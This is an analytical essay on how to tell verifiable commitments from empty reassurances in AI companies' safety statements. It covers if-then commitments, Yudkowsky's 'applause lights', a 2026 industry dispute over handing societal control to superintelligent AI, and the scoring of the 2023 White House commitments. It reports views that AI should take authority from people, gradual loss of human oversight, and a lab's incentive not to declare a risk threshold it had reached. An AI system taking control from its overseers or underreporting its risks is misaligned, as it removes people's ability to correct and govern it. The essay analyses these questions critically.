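# Vague reassurance and real commitments in public statements about advanced AI

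## What separates a commitment from a reassurance

AI companies, governments and campaigners make many public statements about what advanced AI may do and what they intend to do about it. Some are commitments, which bind a named actor to an action that other people can later verify. Others are vague reassurances, which offer comfort about the future without binding anyone to a verifiable action. Both can use the same firm verbs and appear in the same document, so readers have to go through it sentence by sentence to find out what a company has promised.

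Many of the statements come from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues define the frontier as "the few most powerful systems", which developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers. Other statements are joint declarations by governments. In one, quoted in Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), 29 countries called themselves "especially concerned" about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. People who sign open letters usually want somebody else to act, and experts writing in journals often do too. Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The figure is precise, but Bengio and colleagues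 do not control the money, so their demand becomes a commitment only if a company or funder adopts it.

A statement can have several audiences. Anyone could read *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post from Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was preparing to sell shares, so investors were also an audience. Anthropic planned to take the subject to lawmakers too, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Staff also read these documents. When Anthropic (2026) introduced a new version of its safety framework (a published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards), it wrote that it had hoped the original would compel its own growing organization to treat safeguards as launch requirements.

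The June post was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable. Other statements are about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. That is more advanced than the goal Bengio and colleagues attribute to the companies, which is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in most cognitive work.

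### One risk, two sentences

Suppose that an invented frontier lab called Larkspur worries that a future model could coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Its chief executive could say this:

> Larkspur takes the risk of biological misuse extremely seriously, and we will ensure that our safeguards keep pace with our models.

Or this:

> Before each release, an outside laboratory will ask 50 volunteers with no biology training to try a harmless task that stands in for making a weapon, with the model's help. If more than five succeed, Larkspur will withhold the model until a second outside team has spent 30 days trying to get such help from it and failed. Both groups will publish their findings. If Larkspur releases the model early, it will owe $100 million to a public-health fund.

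The six-part checklist is a set of questions that a reader can put to either sentence.

| Question | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Larkspur | Larkspur |
| What do they do? | "Ensure" that safeguards "keep pace" | Withhold the model |
| When, or on what trigger? | No answer | When more than 5 of 50 volunteers succeed |
| By what measure? | No answer | 30 days of attempts without a success |
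| Who checks? | No answer | An outside laboratory and a second outside team |
| What follows from failure? | No answer | A $100 million payment |

The first sentence makes clear only who will act. Safeguards and models have no common unit, so nobody could show that the safeguards had fallen behind, even though "ensure" sounds firm. The sentence is close to what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an applause light, a statement that signals approval of something popular and proposes nothing. The second sentence makes a commitment that somebody could catch Larkspur breaking.

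Real statements usually score somewhere in between. The first four questions test whether a statement is a commitment at all, because nobody can check a statement that lacks an actor, an act, a date or trigger, or some measure. The last two concern how easily the actor could break the promise without being noticed or without facing consequences.

### Where the questions come from

Political scientists had the same problem with election manifestos. To measure how often parties keep their promises, they needed a rule for what to count. *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) counts only statements in which a party binds itself to a single, specific act or result that "can be clearly determined to have occurred or not". The study found 18,743 such pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries.

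The firmness of the verb does not matter under this rule. A party can make a pledge with "we support" or "we favor" if it backs a testable action without qualification. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" is not a pledge because it names no testable action, and Larkspur's first sentence fails for the same reason.

The checklist's first two questions, who and what, come from this definition, as does the idea behind the fourth, that there must be some way to tell whether a commitment was kept. People who study elections need the other questions less, because the term of office sets a deadline, opponents and journalists check the results, and voters can punish failure.

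Coders who apply the rule still have to use judgment. Nine researchers independently read part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto and found 99 pledges between them, but on average two researchers agreed on only 74 percent of these. When seven researchers judged whether parties had fully, partially or not fulfilled 40 pledges, pairs of them agreed 93 percent of the time, though they all worked from the same evidence, gathered by the specialist on each country. Deciding whether somebody made a promise looks harder than deciding whether they kept it. *Narrow but underdetermined*, an article on this coding work, traces part of the difficulty to language, because coders weigh the parts of a sentence differently and some words mean different things to different audiences. Two careful readers could therefore also disagree about a grade on the six-part checklist, and it is useful to see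 which question they disagree on.

Ordinary listeners judge promises differently from experts. In a doctoral thesis, Mueller compared the nine experts with more than 90 paid online coders and found that the experts had a much narrower idea of what an election promise is. For *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?*, Krishnarajan and Jensen (2021) ran experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark, varying the speaker, the firmness of the statement, the policy and the numbers given. Respondents counted a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. If the same holds for statements about AI, much of the public will hear a promise in Larkspur's first sentence.

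AI companies also have to make promises about models that do not exist yet, a difficulty that parties mostly do not face. What matters is what a model can do, whatever the date, and if-then commitments address this by depending on capabilities. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs more time. In his worked example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model has that ability, the company may offer it only if a determined user would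 reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A company that cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

Most of the work is turning such a trigger into a measurement. The ideal test would give novices the model and basic laboratory equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that test, so Karnofsky describes progressively weaker substitutes. Testers can use a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the AI over chat to learn which steps are hardest. Most often they ask the model biology questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close, so he suggests acting when tests indicate that the capability is near rather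 than waiting until it has clearly arrived.

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts the contents of a good safety framework under five headings, which match the checklist fairly well. "Limits" are the trigger, "protections" are what the company must do, "evaluation" is the measure, and "accountability" covers who checks. Bengio and colleagues likewise wanted if-then commitments to be "detailed and independently scrutinized". The fifth heading, "response", only partly covers what follows from failure. It deals with a company that finds its protections inadequate and pauses, but not with one that carries on. For that case, Karnofsky looked to outside auditors and eventually to regulation. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run.

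A safety framework can leave some questions unanswered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. All 12 had something on accountability, a heading METR describes as covering "intentions".

### Vague, ambiguous, general, hedged, conditional

People often call any unsatisfying statement vague. The word covers several different faults, and some things that are not faults.

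A word is vague, in the strict sense, when it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 meters in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him further won't settle it. "Larkspur will slow down if its models become dangerous" is vague in the same way. Many models would fall between plainly harmless and plainly dangerous, and more testing would not settle whether they count as "dangerous".

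An ambiguous statement has two or more separate readings. "Larkspur will share its safety tests with the government" could mean the test questions or the test results. If asked, the speaker can say which was meant. A speaker cannot clear up a vague word that way. Someone who announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen is drawing a new line rather than reporting what the word means. A company does the same when it replaces "dangerous" with "more than five volunteers out of 50". The new line makes checking possible, and critics can fairly object to where the company put it.

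General wording can still be clear. "Larkspur will have an outside body test every model before release" doesn't specify the body or the tests, but anyone can find out whether such a test took place. The term "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. General wording is also useful when someone can't or needn't give details. A girl who asks for a toy rather than clothes narrows the choice without having to specify the gift, and a company may not know in January which laboratory will have room in June. Adding detail to a claim also makes it less likely to be true.

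A hedge weakens the speaker's commitment to an action without making the action itself less clear. In a passage quoted by METR, the safety framework of xAI, the frontier lab that develops the Grok models, refers to "thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". Even if the thresholds are exact numbers, the word "may" means xAI could ignore all of them without making the statement false.

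A conditional statement can be a real commitment, though it can look like a hedge because the act it describes might never happen. "If more than five volunteers succeed, Larkspur will withhold the model" binds Larkspur completely once the condition is met. But the condition has to be specific. "If the risks become unacceptable, we will pause" doesn't define "unacceptable", so in practice the company decides when it applies.

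A speaker can be vague without lying. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that vague words let people who are uncertain stay truthful and still inform their listeners. A listener who hears that Safia is tall rightly raises their estimate of her height, even without learning a number. AI developers have real uncertainty to report. Anthropic found the capability levels it had set in advance far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not establish that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. A company in that position would be vague but honest if it wrote "we are not sure."

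### What the checklist cannot show

A promise can answer all six questions and still be unimportant. Suppose Larkspur promises to email every customer a one-page safety leaflet on the first Monday of March, hires an accounting firm to count the emails, and agrees to pay $1,000 for each customer it misses. This is a full commitment, but it makes nobody safer. Judging whether a commitment is important requires a separate argument about which risks are large.

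Readers also can't observe sincerity. A person can mean a vague sentence or have no intention of honoring a precise one. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that senders lose nothing by sending. The respondents in Krishnarajan and Jensen's experiments were trying to judge sincerity directly. The checklist instead covers acts that a reader could verify without knowing anyone's motives.

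The hardest thing to know in advance is whether the promised act would help. Karnofsky (2026), who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of its framework, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had thought. The old version had pushed the company to concentrate on stopping theft of its models, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the emphasis drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have improved the company's security in general. A commitment can also distort judgment when triggering it has serious consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts the company's reasoning that reaching a higher threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare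 that it had reached one. Larkspur's second sentence avoids some of this distortion by leaving the count to an outside laboratory.

Karnofsky was defending a change that he had pushed for and that gave his company more freedom, so his case deserves some skepticism. He does grant that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. He also believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons without something very much like the old framework. His complaint is about committing to the wrong act, which is a reason to choose the act carefully and to state openly how the promise can change. It gives less support to sentences like Larkspur's first, which commit to no act.

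Some plans in Anthropic's new framework fall between a commitment and a reassurance. The company calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and will grade its own progress on them. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds weaknesses better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Such a goal has an actor, an action and a rough measure of success, so it tells the public more than a reassurance does. But because it is nonbinding, Anthropic would not break a promise by missing it.

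## The reversal test, from a 2007 speech to the 2026 dispute over human control

Yudkowsky coined the term "applause light" after an awkward exchange at the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A speaker had called for democratic, multinational development of AI, and Yudkowsky went to the microphone to find out what that meant. As he tells it in *Applause Lights* (2007), he described two scenarios. In the first, a group of democratic republics builds AI together, with the usual politicking, and some interest groups gain far more influence than others. In the second, rebels in a basement build an AI and tell it to poll everyone in the world, giving phones to people who have none, and do whatever the majority says. He asked which was more democratic, and whether the speaker would feel safe with either.

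Yudkowsky asked whether the speaker thought democratic politics worked well enough in practice or that voting was morally right in itself. The speaker replied that the first scenario sounded like a magazine editorial and the second like a film plot. When Yudkowsky asked what kind of process the speaker had in mind, the speaker suggested something like the Human Genome Project, an international research effort. Yudkowsky asked how interest groups would settle their conflicts in such a project, and the speaker said, "I don't know."

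The speaker later objected that Yudkowsky had shortened the answers, and that the full reply had described the conflict problem as important and unsolved. Yudkowsky accepted that the recording differed from his memory. The story is therefore more useful as an illustration than as evidence against the speaker.

Yudkowsky argues that if all groups wanted the same policies, they would cooperate and nobody would need democracy. He concludes that the substance of a democracy is the mechanism that settles disagreements, whether that is a majority vote, an elected legislature or even an AI that responds to voters. Someone who calls for a "democratic" solution with no mechanism in mind hasn't made a proposal, only used a word that audiences like. Yudkowsky compares it to the sign that tells a studio audience when to clap.

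Someone who doesn't know how the Human Genome Project settled its disputes can still know that the arrangement worked, and "copy that project" is at least a place to start. The word "multinational" also rules out having one country or one company build advanced AI first, which some people would prefer.

Yudkowsky treats this case as unusual because he had mistaken the sentence for a policy suggestion. Most applause lights are more blatant, he writes, and a simple reversal test can detect them. His example is "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI." The reverse, "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI," sounds abnormal, so the original is probably what anyone would say and conveys no new information. He also wrote a mock speech made up entirely of such sentences, including a warning against needlessly confronting "entirely unnecessary dangers".

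A statement is uninformative if everyone would make it. For example, suppose that 40 out of 100 AI companies will spend heavily on safety. If all 100 say that safety matters, a listener should still put the chance that any one of them will spend heavily at 40 percent. If only those 40 and 20 of the others say it, the chance for a company that says it rises to two in three.

### Older critiques of empty language

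Complaints about empty public language are much older than 2007, and some of them catch things that the reversal test misses.

In the late 1930s the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American group that taught the public to recognize propaganda, listed "glittering generalities" as a common device. A propagandist using it attaches a "virtue word" such as freedom, honor or democracy to a program, so that people approve of the program without examining the evidence. The program itself can be very specific, whereas an applause light has no specific proposal behind it. For example, a bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits could contain 200 pages of exact provisions under the title "AI Freedom Act". The danger is that people will support the bill because of its title and not read the provisions.

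In "Politics and the English Language" (1946), George Orwell complained that writers tack together ready-made phrases, like the sections of a prefabricated henhouse, instead of choosing words for their meaning. Such phrases save the writer from thinking and can keep the reader from picturing something ugly. Orwell's example is "pacification" for the bombing of defenseless villages. The reversal test would miss this word, because plenty of people would say that an army should not pacify a region. Orwell also noticed that defenders of every kind of regime call it a democracy. Yudkowsky's essay gives an example from a dictator who considered his country already democratic, although it still lacked "the expression of the people's will".

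In "On Bullshit", a 1986 essay that became a short book in 2005, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether the words are true. One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers mainly to come across as a patriot. Precise claims can be bullshit too. If Larkspur's chief executive tells a reporter that the company's safeguards stop 99.7 percent of dangerous requests, and has no idea whether they do, the claim is bullshit even though it is fresh, specific and easy to deny. But only someone who knew what the executive believed could call it that. An applause light, by contrast, can be entirely sincere, and the speaker in 2007 may have cared a great deal about democracy.

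The reversal test is easier to apply than Frankfurt's idea because it needs only the sentence and a guess about what other people would say. Its errors tend to come from that guess.

### Where the test fails

A reader may not know who holds the reverse of a statement. Some pacifists refuse on principle to weigh a war's opportunities against its risks, and people can take the same view of a technology. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. Some supporters might have weighed the benefits and found them too small, while others might think no benefit could justify the gamble. The second group rejects balancing the risks and opportunities, at least for superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's own example may be less empty now than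 it was in 2007.

Repeating something that everyone already believes can also be useful. The heads of five frontier labs might each want to slow down but expect the other four to carry on. If all five say in public that nobody should race, each learns what the others are prepared to say and knows that the rest have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It can make cooperation possible where private agreement could not, although talk alone doesn't stop any of the five from racing anyway.

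Silence can be informative in the same way. If four of the five make the statement and the fifth declines, people will wonder about the fifth, even though nobody has asserted the reverse. Likewise, in the second case of the 100 companies, the announcement was informative because 40 of them kept quiet. The reversal test doesn't account for silence because it compares a sentence only with its opposite.

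Yudkowsky allows a further exception. A sentence that is uninformative alone can still introduce a topic, stress the importance of a specific proposal, criticize an unbalanced one, or point out a connection the listener had not made. He concludes only that a sentence is probably an applause light "if no specifics follow", so a reader has to look at the rest of a speech before dismissing its opening line.

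The test can also wrongly pass a sentence that proposes nothing. Many people believe the reverse of "Our country should be more religious," but the sentence doesn't commit the speaker to anything. A speaker can make a platitude sound brave by hinting that somebody disagrees. If Larkspur announces that it, for one, believes children should be safe, listeners may wonder whether its competitors do.

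### The November 2026 dispute over human control

By late 2026, the statement "People should stay in charge of the future" had become contested inside the AI industry, or at least several executives spoke as if it had, even though it looks like a perfect applause light.

The argument had begun to surface in October, when Dean Ball gave a lecture at Harvard. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted a future in which machines replace people as the driving force of society. In his account, people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

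Other executives then spoke up for human control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither said who favored a handover.

Three days later, Mills (2026) supplied a name in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Her sources said some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once statistics show that self-driving cars, for example, are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Likewise, if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. Mills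 connected the idea to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. She also reported that he wanted people to stay in charge in many other cases, even where they would make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit reproduced in full in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. He then distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing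 a cancer drug or writing software from end to end. He described his view on automating tasks as mixed. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

The evidence that anyone holds the reverse view is mostly secondhand. Mills relied on people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. Ball works for Anthropic's main rival, but he described the view as common across AI safety circles and told Mills that some people think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule over people. The employee called this "not my preferred outcome", but better than everyone dying.

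An old Anthropic slide with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box" is weaker evidence of the company's vision than it sounds. Mills presented the phrase as Anthropic's own description, but Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes it in parentheses, within a question about what the vision should be. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval, and finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

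Much of the quarrel comes from the fact that "people should stay in charge" has several readings, and each has a different reverse.

| Reading | Its reverse | Who appears to hold the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| People should keep authority over society | People should hand authority to AI | Some Anthropic employees, according to Mills; Amodei and Altman both reject it |
| People will keep authority over society | AI will end up with it | The lab employee whom Teslo quotes, and many others in the industry, according to Ball |
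| People should keep every important task in their own hands | AI should complete some important tasks alone | Nearly every company that sells AI agents, and Amodei in some cases |

On the first reading, the two chief executives hardly differ. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase for turning governance over to AI. The second reading is a forecast, and people who dislike it but believe it would need to hear how somebody could prevent it, which a slogan does little to explain. As for the third, Amodei argued that no leading company differs much from Anthropic, because they all release models that automate more and more work.

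Ball's lecture also suggests a problem with Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI posted with a note that the views were his own, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people assisted by AI. Human managers would only slow the company down, so they have a strong incentive to step back. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, people lose control of it through a long series of decisions about tasks, without anyone deciding that AI should govern. Amodei and Altman can both sincerely oppose government by AI and still help to bring about something close to it.

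### What "humans in charge" leaves open

"Humans in charge" passes the reversal test, if only because a few people seem to disagree with it. But no one can tell from it what the speaker will do. Wang wrote that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's post but noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so, Common Dreams reported. Wang had not described the alternative path either.

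Amodei similarly accused unnamed rival chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". He had reasons to belittle them, since he was defending himself against competitors a week after Anthropic's shares began trading. Still, it is fair to ask any company that uses the phrase, including his own, what it does differently in its products.

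OpenAI gave a partial answer on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The title is the slogan itself, but this time some specifics followed. Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next word, on average, as someone guessing among ten equally likely words.

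They also wrote that in September OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of seriousness than the slogan, although the size of the cost is OpenAI's own judgment.

This was more than an applause light by Yudkowsky's standard. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that did not. They answered some of the questions on the six-part checklist and left the harder ones for later. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

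One sentence in the OpenAI post claims to be a commitment. Altman and Brockman wrote that if superintelligence required surrendering human control of the future, they would prefer to go without it, and that other frontier labs should be ready to commit to the same. This has some content because it ranks two outcomes, which the employee in Teslo's essay might rank differently. It could also create common knowledge if the other labs repeated it. But Altman and Brockman did not specify what would count as surrendering control. In Ball's scenario, people give up control gradually, and a lab could keep building throughout while insisting that control had not yet been surrendered.

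Mowshowitz is harsher. He thinks most AI leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan themselves, and are "mumbling applause light terms" in the meantime. Not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that would avoid a handover without being at least as bad. He also discusses a more detailed proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. Mowshowitz says that this would require a cap on the rate of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz seems right that nobody has a complete plan, but he is less fair to proposals like OpenAI's, which at least give critics a measure and a principle to dispute.

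Amodei's position has similar gaps. He wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Both statements are hedged, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not say where to draw the line. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each version speeds up work on the next. That may be compatible with meaningful supervision, but outsiders can't tell without a definition. Amodei gave a more concrete example of keeping humans in control when he cited Anthropic's refusal to let its current models be used for autonomous weapons, despite the threat of legal sanctions.

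His main answer to the charge in Axios was that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI, which brings back the question from 2007. Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI industry, collected his statements on how this would work. When a CBS interviewer asked in September whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he would hand it to "the right combination of governments". When she pressed him, he said he didn't know about handing it over and spoke of "some kind of joint governance", which would take years to arrange. In February he had suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, but he would not do it yet because legislatures are so slow.

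In an earlier post, *governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds of AI systems, but admitted that "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". That is close to what the speaker told Yudkowsky in 2007, and just as honest, but the speaker, unlike OpenAI, was not building the technology. Until such a mechanism exists, most of these decisions stay with the companies building AI.

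## The 2023 White House commitments and how they were scored

Some of the companies in the dispute over human control had made written promises to the US government three years earlier. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

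The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out all eight commitments in about three pages, and some are worded much more precisely than others. In the document, red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

| Commitment | Phrase from the text | What a reader would still need to know |
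|---|---|---|
| Red-team new models | "give significant attention to" five areas of risk | How much attention is significant |
| Share safety information | "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" | Whether any sharing has to happen, and when |
| Protect model weights | "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Very little, but only insiders can check |
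| Reward outsiders who report flaws | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | Which flaws have to qualify |
| Label AI-made audio and images | "develop robust mechanisms" | How robust, and by when |
| Report on new models | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | Which releases are significant |
| Research risks to society | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | What empowering a team involves |
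| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | "support research and development" | How much support, and of what kind |

On the six-part checklist, every commitment names an actor. New releases trigger the promises to test and report, but most of the others have no trigger or deadline. The text doesn't assign anyone to check compliance or set a consequence for failure. The reporting promise is the easiest for outsiders to verify, because the report is the evidence.

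The commitments about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every later flagship model, but if it means the day of release, they don't apply to a company in second place. The version for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is clearer because the comparison is with the company's own most advanced model.

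That version also added exceptions. Companies had to test for the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This limit is sensible for an image generator, which is unlikely to copy itself onto other computers. Testing and information sharing also had to be consistent with "contractual obligations". Because companies write their own contracts, this exception could excuse them from much of the testing and sharing.

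### From loose wording to yes or no

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out which promises the companies had kept. The commitments included no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough, so the researchers wrote their own. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording, and scored every company one or zero on each, for a total of 480 scores. A company received a one if the researchers found a public document of its own, published by December 31, 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator described. They did not count leaks, journalism or outside analysis.

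When an indicator applied to a specific model, the researchers used the company's flagship. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that the wording of the July 2023 commitments may not have covered.

Two of the four researchers scored all 480 pairs independently and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. All four then discussed the other 117. Wang and colleagues call the 76 percent substantial agreement, but two people who each gave ones to a random half of the pairs would agree about 50 percent of the time. The researchers who judged whether parties had kept their election pledges agreed far more often, but they judged only pledges already chosen for being testable. Wang and colleagues attribute much of their own disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments.

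The seventh commitment shows how much Wang and colleagues had to decide when scoring. Its title refers to research on societal risks, including "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". The operative sentence commits companies "generally" to five things: empowering their trust and safety teams, furthering research on AI safety, improving privacy, keeping children safe, and managing AI's risks "so that its benefits can be realized". Wang and colleagues turned the first four into indicators but created no separate indicator for the fifth.

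To score the first, they had to define an empowered trust and safety team. They required a company to explicitly name such a team and show that it has adequate resources, authority to act on risks, or both. Google passed because its trust and safety team carries out reviews before products launch, and Inflection because its safety team can block malicious users. The other 14 failed, including OpenAI, which had a Safety and Security Committee but did not mention a trust and safety team.

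A more lenient scorer might accept any named internal group for AI safety or ethics. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Scale AI all had one, so eight companies would pass instead of two, and the score on this indicator would rise from 13 percent to 50 percent. A stricter scorer might ask for proof that the team had once delayed a launch, and perhaps no company would pass.

Wang and colleagues made similar rulings on the other three indicators. For protecting children, they counted partnerships with groups that fight child sexual abuse but not funding for outside research. They gave Meta the point, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, because they credited helpful steps even when a company also did something contradictory. They gave Adobe no point for safety research because they did not regard its work on AI fairness as safety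 research. That is a defensible use of the term, but it means Adobe got no credit for work on bias under a commitment whose title mentions bias.

Under the fourth commitment, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Either option would satisfy this wording, but the rubric has one point for each. Google and Meta took only the second and scored 50 percent. Inflection had no existing program but still lost a point for not adding AI to one. The average score for this commitment was 34 percent, and it would have been 50 if either option had earned full marks.

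Reviewers also disagreed about whether OpenAI's bounty program covered its models. Wang and colleagues credited the company with a bounty that did. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses the labs' safety work, told Transformer in 2024 that the program excluded problems with OpenAI's models. He added that the commitment's language was vague enough that a bounty with many such exclusions would arguably comply.

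### The scores

The average score was 53.3 percent, according to the results section of the paper published in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. The paper's abstract gives 54 percent, the abstract on the proceedings' web page gives 52, and the abstract of a longer version gives 53.

OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, or four indicators. All 16 companies had described their models' capabilities, which they also have commercial reasons to do. None satisfied the indicator for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had created a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit for it because it covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact.

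Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, including Apple, IBM, Meta and Nvidia. The published paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent for this commitment, because the two figures score Palantir differently. The longer version of the paper gives Palantir all three points by default because the company does not seem to develop frontier models. Scoring Palantir at zero lowers the average to 17 percent and Palantir's overall score from 47 to 37 percent.

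Companies scored highest, averaging 92 percent, on labeling AI-made audio and images. Half of them received all four points automatically because they had no flagship model that produces either. The other eight still averaged about 84 percent, so the high score was mostly earned. Leaving out the 32 automatic points would lower the overall average from 53 percent to 50. Scoring choices like this can change the score for one commitment a great deal, but they have much less effect on the overall average.

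### What a zero means

A company could score zero without breaking a promise, because only the sixth commitment, on reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have an excellent program for catching spies among its staff and not disclose it, since the details might help a thief. It might also lack permission to reveal what it had told a government.

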